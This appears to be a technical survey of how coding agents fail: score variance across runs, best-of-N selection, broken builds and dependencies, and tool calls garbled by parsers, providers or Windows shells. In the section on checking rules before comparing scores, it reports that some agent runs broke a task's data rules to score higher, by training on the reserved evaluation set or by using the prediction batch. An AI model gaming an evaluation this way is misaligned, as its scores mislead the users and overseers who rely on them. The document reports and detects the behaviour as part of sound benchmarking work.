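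Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues applied the ICC to coding agents in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). In each of four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images, an agent had to find a published specialist model and write code to run it. They varied the information the agent received, its reasoning, its instructions to verify the answer, its time limit and the underlying model, and ran every combination five times. In 42% of the combinations, the agent finished within the time limit in some runs but not in others.

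In this study, the ICC compares combinations of settings instead of tasks. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between the combinations accounted for 46.1% of the variance in scores on three of the tasks. The other 53.9% came from repeating the same combination. Averaging over *n* runs raises the share that reflects real differences to

$$\rho_n = \frac{n \cdot \text{ICC}}{1+(n-1)\,\text{ICC}}.$$

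With an ICC of 0.461, five runs bring this share to 81%, just above the usual threshold of 80%.

Five runs is far fewer than the 72 calculated earlier because the combinations differed so much, with some agents receiving a complete recipe for the task and others no help. The six pairings in the flight study were much more alike. Their means and standard deviations imply that only about 9% of the variance came from the choice of pairing, and by the same formula it would take more than 40 runs of each pairing to reach 80%.

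### Keeping the best of three attempts

A user who only wants one good program has an easier problem than a team ranking harnesses, because the user doesn't need to know which pairing is better on average. After three runs, the user can test the three finished programs directly.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what this approach would have achieved in Study 2. The approach discards any attempt that broke the data rules or failed to run, then keeps the program with the highest score on the evaluation set. The table shows how the chosen programs performed on the flights the agents never saw.

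| Attempts | Median AUC | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | 0.7220 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.7355 | 0.7641 |
| 5 | 0.7526 | 0.7409 | 0.7645 |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.7460 | 0.7663 |

Taking the best of three attempts instead of one raised the median score by 0.0081, with a 95% interval from 0.0063 to 0.0098. Chance alone would produce about the same gain. If scores follow a bell curve, the median of the best of three lies 0.82 standard deviations above the median of a single attempt, or about 0.0088 here. Extra attempts mostly protect against a bad run. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076.

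The approach worked because, within a pairing, the evaluation set ranked the programs almost exactly as the hidden flights did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Choosing by the hidden scores themselves would have kept programs with the same median. But the researchers devised the policy after scoring the runs and calculated its results by resampling those runs, so nobody has yet tested it on new ones.

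Several attempts with a cheap model can match one attempt with an expensive model. The best of three attempts with GLM-5.3 Flash had a median of 0.7473, compared with 0.7482 for a single attempt with GLM-5.3. At list prices, the three attempts cost about a fifth as much.

The harness also affects the price. On one endpoint in Study 1, a run cost about 8 cents through pi and 23 times as much through Claude Code. Endpoints usually charge less for text they have stored from earlier requests. This endpoint reused nearly all of pi's input but at most 11% of Claude Code's. The same service reused Claude Code's input normally with another model, so the problem was specific to the combination of Claude Code and this endpoint.

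### Check the rules before comparing scores

Ten of the 312 runs in Study 2 broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Five trained on the evaluation set, which the rules reserved for checking. The other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they had to predict, so the prediction for one flight depended on which others were in the batch. Excluding these ten lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

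More attempts make this problem worse. Someone who picked three of the 312 runs at random and kept the highest-scoring one would end up with one of those seven programs about 7% of the time. With ten runs, the chance rises to about 20%. A user should reject runs that broke the rules before comparing scores.

Some of the high scores may reflect real skill at predicting delays, because the evaluation set gave those programs extra data from the same year as the hidden flights. None of the runs had access to the hidden flights. But once a program has trained on the evaluation set, its score on that set no longer measures how well it handles new flights. A program that needs a whole batch of flights may also work badly for someone who wants a prediction for a single flight.

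The researchers found the violations by tracing how each program used the data and then reading the code that the traces flagged. This method can miss kinds of rule-breaking that nobody thought to look for. The researchers recommend preventing violations where possible. For example, agents can't train on the correct answers if they can submit predictions for scoring but never see those answers.

A program can follow every rule and still fit the test period too closely. Scores on the evaluation set were an excellent guide to performance on other flights from 2006, but a much weaker guide to performance the following year. When the researchers retrained the programs from Studies 2 and 3 and tried them on a million flights from 2007, the average gain over the starting script fell by about two-thirds, from 0.0280 to 0.0092. Of the 446 programs that followed the rules, 33 did worse than the starting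 script, although none had on the 2006 flights. The starting script itself scored slightly higher on the 2007 flights, so they were not harder to predict. The benefit of choosing the best of three programs also shrank, from 0.0081 to 0.0022.

### When another attempt helps

Repetition needs a check that reliably separates good programs from bad ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for how far an imperfect check limits the result. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability *p*, and the check accepts a correct program with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. If the user makes *N* attempts and picks at random among the accepted programs, the chance of ending up with a correct one is

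$$S_N = \frac{tp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = tp + f(1-p).$$

As *N* grows, this approaches *tp*/*s*, the share of accepted programs that are correct. More attempts cannot raise it further.

Suppose an agent builds a correct temperature app 30% of the time, and the user's test accepts every correct app but also 20% of the wrong ones. If the agent retries until an app passes, the user gets a correct app 30% of the time with one attempt, 56% with up to three and 68% with up to ten. Further attempts don't raise that figure. With a perfect test, ten attempts would reach 97%. On a harder task, where the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, the limit with the same imperfect test falls to 21%, so most of the programs that pass are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in mathematical reasoning, where the more attempts a model needs before an answer passes an imperfect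 check, the more likely that answer is to be wrong.

A test suite can also become less reliable when the user switches to a better model. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the early open model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, which simple tests are less likely to catch. It is much easier to check whether code compiles, so repeated attempts are well suited to compilation errors.

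An overly strict check causes a different problem if the user makes only one attempt. Iyengar analyzed an agent on SWE-bench Verified whose patches had to pass a language model judge. With a single attempt, this filter lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches when there was no other patch to use instead.

Even a perfect check can't help if every attempt fails. The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average of 27% of a set of 128 mathematics problems in one attempt at each. Ten attempts at each raise this to 61%, not the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. Coding agents also consistently fail some tasks. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not solved by any of the 175 submitted systems.

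Different models often fail on the same problems, which limits the value of mixing them. Dividing the attempts between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another small model, Gemma-7B, raised success by 1.6 points. The gain would have been 5 points if the two models had failed independently. These are old models, and newer ones may share more or fewer failures.

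## Where builds break

To use software that an agent delivers, a user installs its dependencies, compiles and links the code if the language requires it, supplies settings such as a database password, starts the program and sends it a first request. Each step can succeed on the agent's machine and fail on a clean one, because the agent's machine accumulates packages, files and running services as the agent works.

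### Dependencies and installation

The temperature app from the first section failed at the earliest stage because the agent had installed Flask without listing it. Vangala and colleagues describe such gaps using three layers of dependencies. Claimed dependencies are the packages the agent lists. Working dependencies also include any packages the code needs but the agent left out. Runtime dependencies are everything the program loads when it runs, including packages that other packages need. The temperature app has no claimed dependencies and one working dependency, Flask. Its runtime dependencies also include Werkzeug, Jinja2 and other libraries that Flask uses.

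An unlisted dependency doesn't always stop a program from running. In one machine learning project, the agent listed scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib, but the code also imported NumPy. The project still ran because the listed packages depend on NumPy, so the installer fetched it too. The program loaded 52 packages in all when it started.

A long runtime list is normal because installers fetch these extra packages automatically, but it gives later installations more ways to go wrong. Unless the agent records exact versions, any of the 52 packages may have changed by the time a colleague installs the project.

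Installation can also fail because two packages need incompatible versions of a third. An agent that installs packages one at a time as errors come up may never see this conflict, since a later installation can replace the version installed earlier and the program may happen to work anyway. A colleague who installs the whole list at once can get an error.

### 300 projects on a clean machine

Vangala and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to Codex, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code with Opus 4.1. The prompts covered web scraping, data analysis, web servers and other common tasks, and asked for complete code, a full list of dependencies with versions, and brief instructions. The researchers tried to run each of the 300 resulting projects on an Ubuntu machine that they reset every time, and 205 (68.3%) ran without help. The table shows the success rates, with the number of projects per agent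 in brackets.

| Agent | Python (40) | JavaScript (35) | Java (25) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemini | 100.0% | 71.4% | 28.0% | 72.0% |
| Codex | 87.5% | 54.3% | 24.0% | 60.0% |
| All three | 89.2% | 61.9% | 44.0% | 68.3% |

The researchers attribute the gap between languages partly to how each one records dependencies. A Python project can use a plain list of package names, while a Java project built with the common tool Maven needs a structured XML file that also specifies when each package applies. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Code did as well in Java as in Python. Claude Code and Gemini differ by 52 points in Java, even though their overall scores are one point apart.

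Missing dependencies caused only 10 of the 95 failures. Bugs in the code caused 50, including wrong file paths, uninitialized variables, malformed Maven files, and broken references in projects where the agent had combined several files into one. Another 16 projects, eight each from Codex and Gemini, were too malformed for the researchers to try running. The causes of the remaining 19 failures included version conflicts and incompatibilities with the operating system. The researchers spent an average of 15 minutes debugging each failed project.

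Some of the study's other figures are inconsistent. It gives the share of projects with incomplete dependency lists as 13% in one place and the number as 13 projects, or 4.3%, in another. The breakdown by agent and language supports the smaller figure. The study also gives two estimates of how many packages a program loads for each one the agent lists: 12.3 or 2.5 for Python, and 18.4 or 9.5 for Java. The success rates don't depend on these numbers, but each agent attempted each prompt only once, so the study can't show whether a second attempt would have failed too. All three models are also now more than a year old.

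### Compilation and linking

In languages such as C and C++, a compiler translates each source file into machine code, and a linker then joins the pieces with any libraries they use. Compilation stops if a library's header files are missing or the wrong version. Even when everything is installed, linking can fail with common linkers if the command lists the libraries in the wrong order. Libraries installed for an earlier project, or files left from an earlier build, can hide either problem on the agent's machine.

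In *Build-Bench*, Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents get through these stages with human-written code. They drew 385 C and C++ projects at random from GitHub and kept the 148 that human experts managed to compile. For each project, the agent started in a fresh Ubuntu container with few packages installed. It read the documentation, wrote a set of commands, ran them and revised them after errors.

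The most common failures were missing packages and version mismatches. Agents often lacked the information to tell which version a project needed. Some gave up after a few attempts, or tried one build method and ignored another the project supported. Others chose the right command but put its flags in the wrong order or partly made them up.

A compiled file is weak evidence that a build succeeded, because a failed build can leave compiled files behind, and a bundled library may compile when the main program does not. The researchers therefore listed the files each project should produce and counted a build as a strict success only if all of them existed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, 85.2% of builds left at least one compiled file, but only 67.6% were strict successes.

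The researchers ran the whole benchmark three times with GPT-4o. The strict success rates were 45.6%, 54.7% and 58.8%, averaging 53.0% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. They offer two explanations for this instability. First, the model may follow different links through the documentation, find different instructions and start with a different recipe. Second, random variation in the model's outputs compounds over many turns.

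In the same study, o3-mini's strict success rate rose from 48.0% to 63.1% when it searched the documentation, and to 68.2% when it was given the correct instructions directly. A run that misses the right documentation page is therefore less likely to succeed.

The success rate varied more between runs than it would if chance acted separately on each project, which would produce a standard deviation of at most about 4 points with 148 projects and an average success rate of 53%. Something may have differed between the runs as a whole. The average number of repair attempts was 4.8 in the worst run and 6.9 and 8.4 in the better ones, but this doesn't show why the model made more attempts in some runs. With only three runs, the extra variation could also be luck.

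With GPT-4o, the agent compiled 54.7% of the projects on the first run, 59.5% within two runs and 65.5% within three. The three-run result is close to that of a single run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If every project had been equally hard and the runs independent, three runs would have compiled about 90%. Instead, the agent failed all three times on about a third of the projects, and these need a better model, better instructions or a person. All the models in the study are old by the standards of late 2026.

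### Configuration and start-up

A program that installs and compiles may still depend on something outside its files. It may read a password from a setting that exists only in the agent's terminal session, or connect to a database that the agent started earlier. In the study by Vangala and colleagues, 14 of the 95 projects that failed started but needed an external service, such as a database, to work fully.

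The order in which a program sets itself up can cause a similar failure. Qwen 3.8 Flash was adding a feature to 1Panel, a program for managing servers. Its new code relied on a validator that only the full server start-up creates, so the code failed when called without that start-up. After one report of the problem, the model moved the validation into the new code, and the feature still worked at the final check.

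This case comes from *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark has 61 tasks in 34 existing software projects. The agent receives an initial request and then further requests that build on its earlier work, as it would from a user who tries the software and asks for more. After each stage, the agent may also get up to two reports of things that don't work. The researchers tested 12 models released or updated between July and September 2026, all in Claude Code.

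In this setting, the agents completed 469 of 732 runs and failed 263. The main cause of 69 failures (26.2%) was a build, type or runtime break, meaning that the agent's changes stopped the program from compiling, starting or running the feature the user had asked for. Of these 69 runs, 65 met none of the task's requirement groups, which are sets of related behaviors that the tests check together. By contrast, of the 70 failed runs in which the program ran but behaved incorrectly, 58 still met some requirements.

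Build and runtime breaks accounted for 17 of the 39 failures by Tencent's Hy3, 9 of 22 by Grok 4.6, 3 of 17 by GPT-6 Astra and none of the 18 by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still failed as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had six such breaks, so avoiding them did not by itself lead to more completed tasks.

A break can also go unfixed while the agent keeps adding features. In one run, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage of a task in the chat program NextChat, then introduced a runtime error in the second. It added features for four more stages without fixing the error, and finished with one of six requirements met. In 59 of the 263 failures, the agent continued to patch the code before restoring a working version. Reports from the user often didn't help either. Of 733 stages that failed after the agent's first response, only 113 (15.4%) passed in full within two corrections.

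Start-up can fail because it takes too long. In a system of several services, the gateway that passes requests to them may wait only a limited time for each to become ready. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan et al., 2026) reports this problem in PetClinic, a sample Java application for a veterinary clinic. Java programs of this kind start slowly, and after the agents' changes PetClinic often missed the gateway's deadline. The same code might have started in time on a faster or less busy machine.

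The researchers' benchmark has seven systems, including PetClinic, each made up of several services. They deliberately slowed the systems down and asked agents to make them fast again without breaking anything. They tested GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three harnesses, running each model in each harness three times on each of 65 tasks. Of the 1,755 runs, 982 scored zero. In 111 of those, the changed system did not build, and in 31 it built but did not start properly. These failures account for about 14% of the zero scores. PetClinic produced 23 of the 31 start-up failures.

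The size of the change mattered too. On a task that required merging more than ten services, all 27 runs scored zero, and 14 of them broke the build. Across the whole benchmark, however, the most common reason for a zero was that the changed system ran correctly but was no faster, which happened in 48.7% of cases. Depending on the pairing, between 23% and 51% of tasks had both zero and positive scores over three runs. Those zeros include every cause, so the mixed results do not show how often the build itself was unstable.

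### The first request

A program can start normally and still fail as soon as someone uses it. This happens when the agent has guessed the format of the requests the program will receive and based its own tests on the same guess.

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found many such cases with *AppSci-Bench*, a benchmark in which a coding agent has to build another agent for a business, such as one that checks invoices, reviews contracts or answers airline customers. The coding agent can question a simulated business user, who gives details only when asked, and explore a copy of the company's systems. After it submits its program, the researchers start the program in a fresh environment with the same structure but different data, and send it new requests.

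Several programs failed on every request that the researchers sent:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 built a banking program that required a field called `message`, but the requests contained a list called `messages`. It rejected the opening check with an error, so the test went no further.
- GPT-OSS-120B built a slide generator that used the wrong names for the parts of an attached file. It rejected all ten test cases in each of three trials.
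- Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a contract reviewer that returned its findings but left out the required yes-or-no verdict. All 50 cases in each of three trials failed.
- GPT-OSS-120B built a program for questions about customer records, and all 150 of its test requests failed. In at least one, it had queried a database table called `cases` that did not exist.

The researchers' own harness, AppSci-Agent, contributed to some of these failures. It divides the work between a coordinating agent and a coding agent that sees only the coordinator's written instructions. In 29 of 292 builds, the coordinator knew the field name for attached files but left it out of those instructions. One contract-review program built by Opus 4.8 looked for the file under three other names and so never read the contract. It scored 0.37, while another build by the same model, whose instructions mentioned the file data, scored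 0.50. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each omitted the field name in 4 of 18 builds that handled attachments. When the two models worked in Claude Code and Codex, where the same agent reads the specification and writes the code, their programs always read the attachments.

### One failed build out of three

Srivastava and colleagues sort unsuccessful builds into three types: the agent submitted nothing, it submitted a program that was broken, or the program ran but performed poorly. They classified 287 builds by seven models in AppSci-Agent:

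| Outcome | Builds |
|---|---|
| Nothing submitted | 28 |
| Submitted but broken | 87 |
| Running but poor | 75 |
| At or above the cutoff for the task | 78 |

These add up to 268, so 19 builds have no reported outcome. A program counted as broken if it failed the opening check or if its defects spoiled more than half of the test cases.

Three of the seven models sometimes submitted nothing. This happened in 17 builds with GPT-OSS-120B, six with Claude Haiku 4.5 and five with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 26 of these 28 builds, the agent used up its 40 turns. In one of those 26, GPT-OSS-120B printed a command as text instead of running it. All seven models, including Claude Opus 5, produced some broken programs. Other programs ran but performed poorly, and some of their faults began with a wrong assumption early in the build.

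The benchmark's main score penalizes an unreliable builder heavily. The agent builds each program three times from the beginning. For each test case *x*, the researchers take the lowest of the three programs' scores, and then average over all the cases in the set *D*:

$$\text{MMS@}3 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \min\big(s_1(x),\, s_2(x),\, s_3(x)\big).$$

MMS stands for "mean minimum score". The researchers also test each program three times and average over every way of choosing one trial from each. If each case is either right or wrong, the score is the share of cases that all three programs get right, much like pass^3. A build that delivers nothing usable scores zero on every case, so one failed build reduces the whole task's score to zero.

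Suppose two builds of an airline assistant each handle 60% of customers correctly and the third does not start. The average score is 40%, but MMS@3 is 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had these scores on the airline task. The next table compares the two measures across all seven tasks, for runs in which AppSci-Agent instructed the model to test and improve its program before submitting it.

| Model | Average score | MMS@3 |
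|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.3% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.7% | 34.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 51.6% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.4% | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.9% | 0.0% |

Opus 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 4.6 points on the average score and by 9.8 points on MMS@3. The highest MMS@3 in the benchmark was 59.1%, by Opus 5 in Claude Code. MMS@3 is a demanding measure, and a company that builds three versions and keeps the best would get better results than the MMS@3 score. With only three builds per task, one unlucky build can move a model's overall score by several points.

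### Repositories written from scratch

*RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the dependency problem by forbidding external packages. Agents had to recreate existing software in another language, from Python to JavaScript in 400 tasks and from C or C++ to Rust in 200. The new program passed only if its output exactly matched the original's on hidden tests.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 51.5% of the JavaScript tasks and 44.6% of the Rust tasks in one harness, and 54.7% and 47.6% in another. Among the open models, runtime errors were infrequent. More often, the agent produced no runnable code, failed one of the four example tests it had been shown, or wrote a program that ran but gave the wrong output. About 40% of the runnable code gave wrong output, so a check that only confirmed that the code started would have accepted many bad programs.

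Testing and repair helped considerably. In one experiment, a second agent wrote new tests, ran the original software to get the correct answers and reported any errors to the first agent. Two rounds of this raised DeepSeek V3.1's success on the JavaScript tasks from 26.1% to 42.9% in the first harness and from 43.8% to 52.1% in the second. Someone moving an old program to a new language could use the same method, but new software has no original to supply the correct answers.

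### Why these rates cannot be pooled

The table shows why combining these studies into one estimate of how often a coding agent delivers a broken build would mean little. The last column uses all attempts as the denominator, including the successful ones.

| Study | Task | What counts as a break | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vangala and colleagues | Write a project from a prompt | Project needs any help to run on a clean machine | 31.7% |
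| Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues | Compile software that people wrote | Any expected file is missing (GPT-4o) | 47.0% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Build an agent for a business | No submission, or most test cases spoiled by defects | 40.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | Extend existing software in stages | Run fails, mainly because of a build, type or runtime break | 9.4% |
| Zhang, Guan and colleagues | Speed up an existing system | Changed system does not build or start | 8.1% |

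Build and runtime breaks caused failures in 9.4% of all runs in the benchmark on evolving requirements, and build and start-up failures caused zero scores in 8.1% of all runs in the one on performance. The gap is wider as a share of unsuccessful runs, at 26.2% of failures in the first benchmark and 14.4% of zero scores in the second, because the second has many more failures of other kinds, especially changes that made nothing faster.

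The studies also had different starting points. In the last two, the agent began with working software and an environment that already contained what the software needed. Those studies might therefore have missed an agent's failure to add a new package to its dependency list, while Vangala and colleagues would have counted the project as a failure if it did not run. But they did not test the programs with hidden requests, so they would have passed some of the programs that failed in AppSci-Bench.

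The models range from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, and no model appears in all five studies. A lower failure rate in a newer study could reflect a better model, an easier task or a narrower definition of failure. A pooled average would depend heavily on the number of runs in each study. If GPT-4o's three rounds were counted as one, the 1,755 performance runs would outweigh the other four studies combined. Comparisons within a study, such as Claude Code against Codex on the same 25 Java prompts, are safer because the task, the machine and the definition of failure stay the same.

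## How tool calls fail and how failures are detected

A failed tool call can make a run go wrong long before anyone tries to install the finished software, because the agent may never get the file, package or test result it needed. If the failure leaves no error message, the agent continues with incorrect information about the project.

The call that installed Flask for the temperature app went through six steps:

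1. The model wrote the call as text. It put the name of the shell tool and the arguments between special markers, with the arguments in JSON, a common format for structured data: `{"command": "pip install flask"}`.
2. A parser, usually part of the serving software, found the markers and turned the text between them into a structured record.
3. A schema check compared the record with the tool's schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types.
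4. The harness passed the command to a shell, which passed it on to the installer, pip.
5. The installer ran and downloaded Flask.
6. The harness collected the output and included it in the next request to the model.

| Step | Typical fault | Signal | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model writes the call | Model prints the command as ordinary text | Reply contains no tool call | Rule that every reply must contain a call |
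| 2. Parser extracts it | Parser garbles or discards a valid call | Parser error, or a reply with no call | Comparison with the model's raw output |
| 3. Schema check | Missing field or nonexistent tool | Validation error | Schema validation; constrained decoding prevents the fault |
| 4. Harness passes it on | Shell removes quotes or cuts the command | Often none | Record of what the program received |
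| 5. Program executes it | Missing file, or a command that never ends | Nonzero exit code or timeout | Exit code, time limit, or a check of the files beforehand |
| 6. Result returns | Harness loses or shortens the output | Missing or partial output | Comparison with the file system |

### A command printed as text

GPT-OSS-120B failed at the first step of building an airline assistant for AppSci-Bench. In the reply, which Srivastava and colleagues reproduce, the model wrote a shell command to submit its final report, but as ordinary text rather than as a tool call. The endpoint therefore returned no tool calls and a label meaning that the model had stopped normally.

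The harness did not run the command and returned an error message saying that every response must include at least one tool call. The command needed no correction, only to be put in a call to the shell tool. Over the whole build, the harness recorded 80 format errors, and the main agent reached its limit of 40 turns without deploying anything. The researchers caution that the printed command is one example and other rejected replies may have had different faults.

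This harness detected the problem because it requires a tool call in every reply. In the loop described in the first section, a reply without a tool call ends the run, so the same mistake would probably have stopped the work without running the command, and its harness would have recorded a normal finish.

### When the serving software loses the call

The software around the model can also cause a missing tool call. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2 on vLLM, a program for serving models. In a test of 4,000 requests, the model made almost 1,300 tool calls on Moonshot's own service, all of them valid. On vLLM, only 218 calls were valid.

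Most of the failures came from the chat template, the rules that turn a conversation into the single text the model reads. This text should end with a marker that opens the model's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template only the settings that the template's code explicitly declares, and Kimi's template did not declare the setting that adds this marker. Without the marker, the model tended to continue the conversation in plain text instead of answering it. In a second fault, vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template pasted the list's code into the prompt.

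The parser also discarded some good calls because it could not split their identifiers. It expected identifiers such as `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes wrote `search:2`, often because earlier calls in the conversation used a similar short form.

The engineer found these faults by examining the model's input text and raw output. Without that text, many of the failures looked like the printed-command case, since the reply contained no call and the model had apparently stopped normally. After the repairs, 1,007 of 1,325 calls were valid. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not included in the request, such as an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation.

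### What a schema check can catch

A schema check would reject a call to that image generator. It also catches models inventing argument names, leaving out required fields and confusing one operation's arguments with another's, all of which *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) describes as frequent faults.

Constrained decoding prevents such errors instead of reporting them afterward. At each step, the serving software rules out every token that would break the schema, and the decoder chooses among the rest. Suppose the model gives the tool names `img_gen`, `search` and `read` probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, but the request includes only the last two. The decoder then picks `search` two-thirds of the time and `read` one-third. The call is always valid, but it may not be useful, because the tool the model rated most probable was unavailable.

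Moonshot's own service uses constrained decoding, but the vLLM setup in the test had no equivalent. Neither constrained decoding nor a schema check checks whether an argument makes sense. For example, a schema that accepts any text as a command will accept `pip install falsk`, where the package name is misspelled.

### The same model from different providers

Anyone with suitable hardware can serve an open model, so customers can often choose between providers. Moonshot AI built the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the test that the vLLM engineer used, to compare these providers. One of its two measures, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls that match the schema. The table shows November 2025 results for some of the services tested on two versions of Kimi K2.

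| Provider | Kimi K2-0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

A provider that made no errors with one version could make many with the other. Small error rates also add up over a run. If errors are independent, a run of 50 calls has an 11% chance of at least one invalid call at SiliconFlow's accuracy on K2-0905, and an 81% chance at Chutes's.

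The other measure, trigger similarity, compares when the model calls a tool at all. Precision *P* is the share of the provider's tool calls made on requests where Moonshot's service also called a tool. Recall *R* is the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider matched. The score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

After the repairs, vLLM's trigger similarity was 83.6%, with 82.0% precision and 85.2% recall. That is about as high as this score can go, because repeated tests of Moonshot's own service averaged 84%. When K2-0905 ran on Groq, all its tool calls had the right form, but its trigger similarity was only 69.5%. Nebius scored 50.6% and made about half as many calls as Moonshot's service. A harness that only validates calls can't detect when the model fails to make a call it should have made.

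Moonshot later released a broader set of tests with its K2.6 model. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd results users had seen. Moonshot's own service now prevents those settings, but the company tested a range of other providers and found "widespread" differences from its official service. The new tests therefore also cover image handling, long outputs and a full coding benchmark. Running them took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each, which is more testing than most customers would do before choosing a provider.

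*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120B. Their accuracy on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, ranged from 80.5% to 86.2%, and the fastest produced text 12 times as quickly as the slowest. Providers may also store a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. *Forty Questions* (2026) examined 104 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Stated precision ranged from 16 bits to 4, and some endpoints stated none. Prices for a single model differed by a factor of up to 30.

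A provider can also add text to the prompt without telling the customer. *AgentProv* (2026) checked nine endpoints for this by comparing their reported input token counts with its own. Five reported extra tokens, which suggests a hidden prompt. In four of the five, there were at most seven extra tokens, and the model's choice of tools still matched that of a trusted copy.

### A bad score that came from a parser

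Provider faults can distort comparisons between models. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 pairings of model and harness on work in Java projects, using 16 scenarios and two simulated users, one neutral and one rude. The overall score combined GPT-5.4's ratings of the trajectories with automated checks. Kimi K2.6, accessed through OpenRouter, came last with 28.1 points out of 100, and the next-lowest score was 45.1.

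The reviews suggest that the score is a poor measure of the model's ability to code. Of 21 reviews of its tool use, 20 reported errors in reading the arguments, and 17 described the same mistake, an extra wrapper around the arguments. For example, a call to read a file might arrive as `{"": {"path": "app.py"}}` instead of `{"path": "app.py"}`. When the arguments arrived without the wrapper, the tools usually worked. In 15 reviews, the agent responded to the error by sending nearly the same malformed call again.

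The researchers blame a bug in OpenRouter's parser. The trajectory alone can't confirm this, because a wrapper the parser added would look the same as one the model wrote. The raw output would settle the question, as it did for the vLLM engineer.

The same study ran GLM-5.1 both on the researchers' own hardware and through OpenRouter. The overall score was 67.3 on their hardware, averaged over five rounds, and 60.6 through OpenRouter. The reviewer also rated tool use higher on their hardware (73 against 61), but the model passed more of the automated checks through OpenRouter (80.6% against 72.5%).

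### Commands that change on the way to the program

A call can pass the schema check and still reach the program in a different form. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows during ordinary work by six developers at one company. It counts a call as changed if the program received a different action from the one the model wrote.

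Several pieces of software handle a command in turn, and each may interpret quotes, backslashes and line breaks differently. In one path through PowerShell, a Windows shell, the JavaScript command `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`, so the program looks for a variable named `test` instead of printing the word. Other paths merge two backslashes into one, split one argument into several, or cut off a long command.

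The researchers could not safely rerun thousands of old commands, so they started the shell as the harness does but replaced the program at the end with a "witness" that only reports what it received. They then used the receiving program's own rules to decide whether the meaning had changed, because two different strings can stand for the same command. In a test with 35 unchanged commands, a text comparison wrongly flagged 15 as changed.

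Claude Code's Bash tool changed 902 of the 7,491 calls (12.0%) that carried code, escape sequences or long text. It changed 67% of calls with a pair of backslashes and all commands of at least 8,000 characters. Across both tools and all types of call, only about 2.5% changed, because most shell commands are short and simple.

Of 663 tool calls that lost backslashes and ran unrepaired, 535 (80.7%) did the wrong thing without reporting an error. For instance, a search pattern that has lost a backslash may still be valid but match different text. By contrast, all 11 commands that the wrapper cut short and that ran unrepaired produced an error.

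The rates depend heavily on the setting. Only 7 of 657 vulnerable calls from two developers outside the company were changed. On Linux, where Claude Code and Codex pass the command to the shell as a single argument, the researchers found no changes in more than 165,000 calls. Some other harnesses do alter commands on Linux. Terminus-2, for example, types them into an interactive shell, which can treat an exclamation mark as a request to repeat an earlier command.

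### Blaming the model for the path

The Windows calls produced 426 errors in which Bash or Python could not read the code. The path had changed the command in 306 of these cases, the model had written faulty code in 84, and a further program inside the command had caused the error in 36. The agent received messages that attributed all 306 errors from changed commands to its own code, although that code had been correct.

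Someone who reads the trajectory afterward has the same problem. Yang and colleagues tested several methods on 102 failures, 56 of which human annotators had agreed to attribute to the path. Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, attributed 97 of the 102 to the coding model when it read each trajectory as a whole. When it worked through the trajectory in smaller parts, it found about half of the path failures but wrongly attributed 20 of the other 46 failures to the path. The witness method identified 54 of the 56 and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path. A stronger model might do better than Qwen2.5-72B, but the trajectory doesn't contain what the program received.

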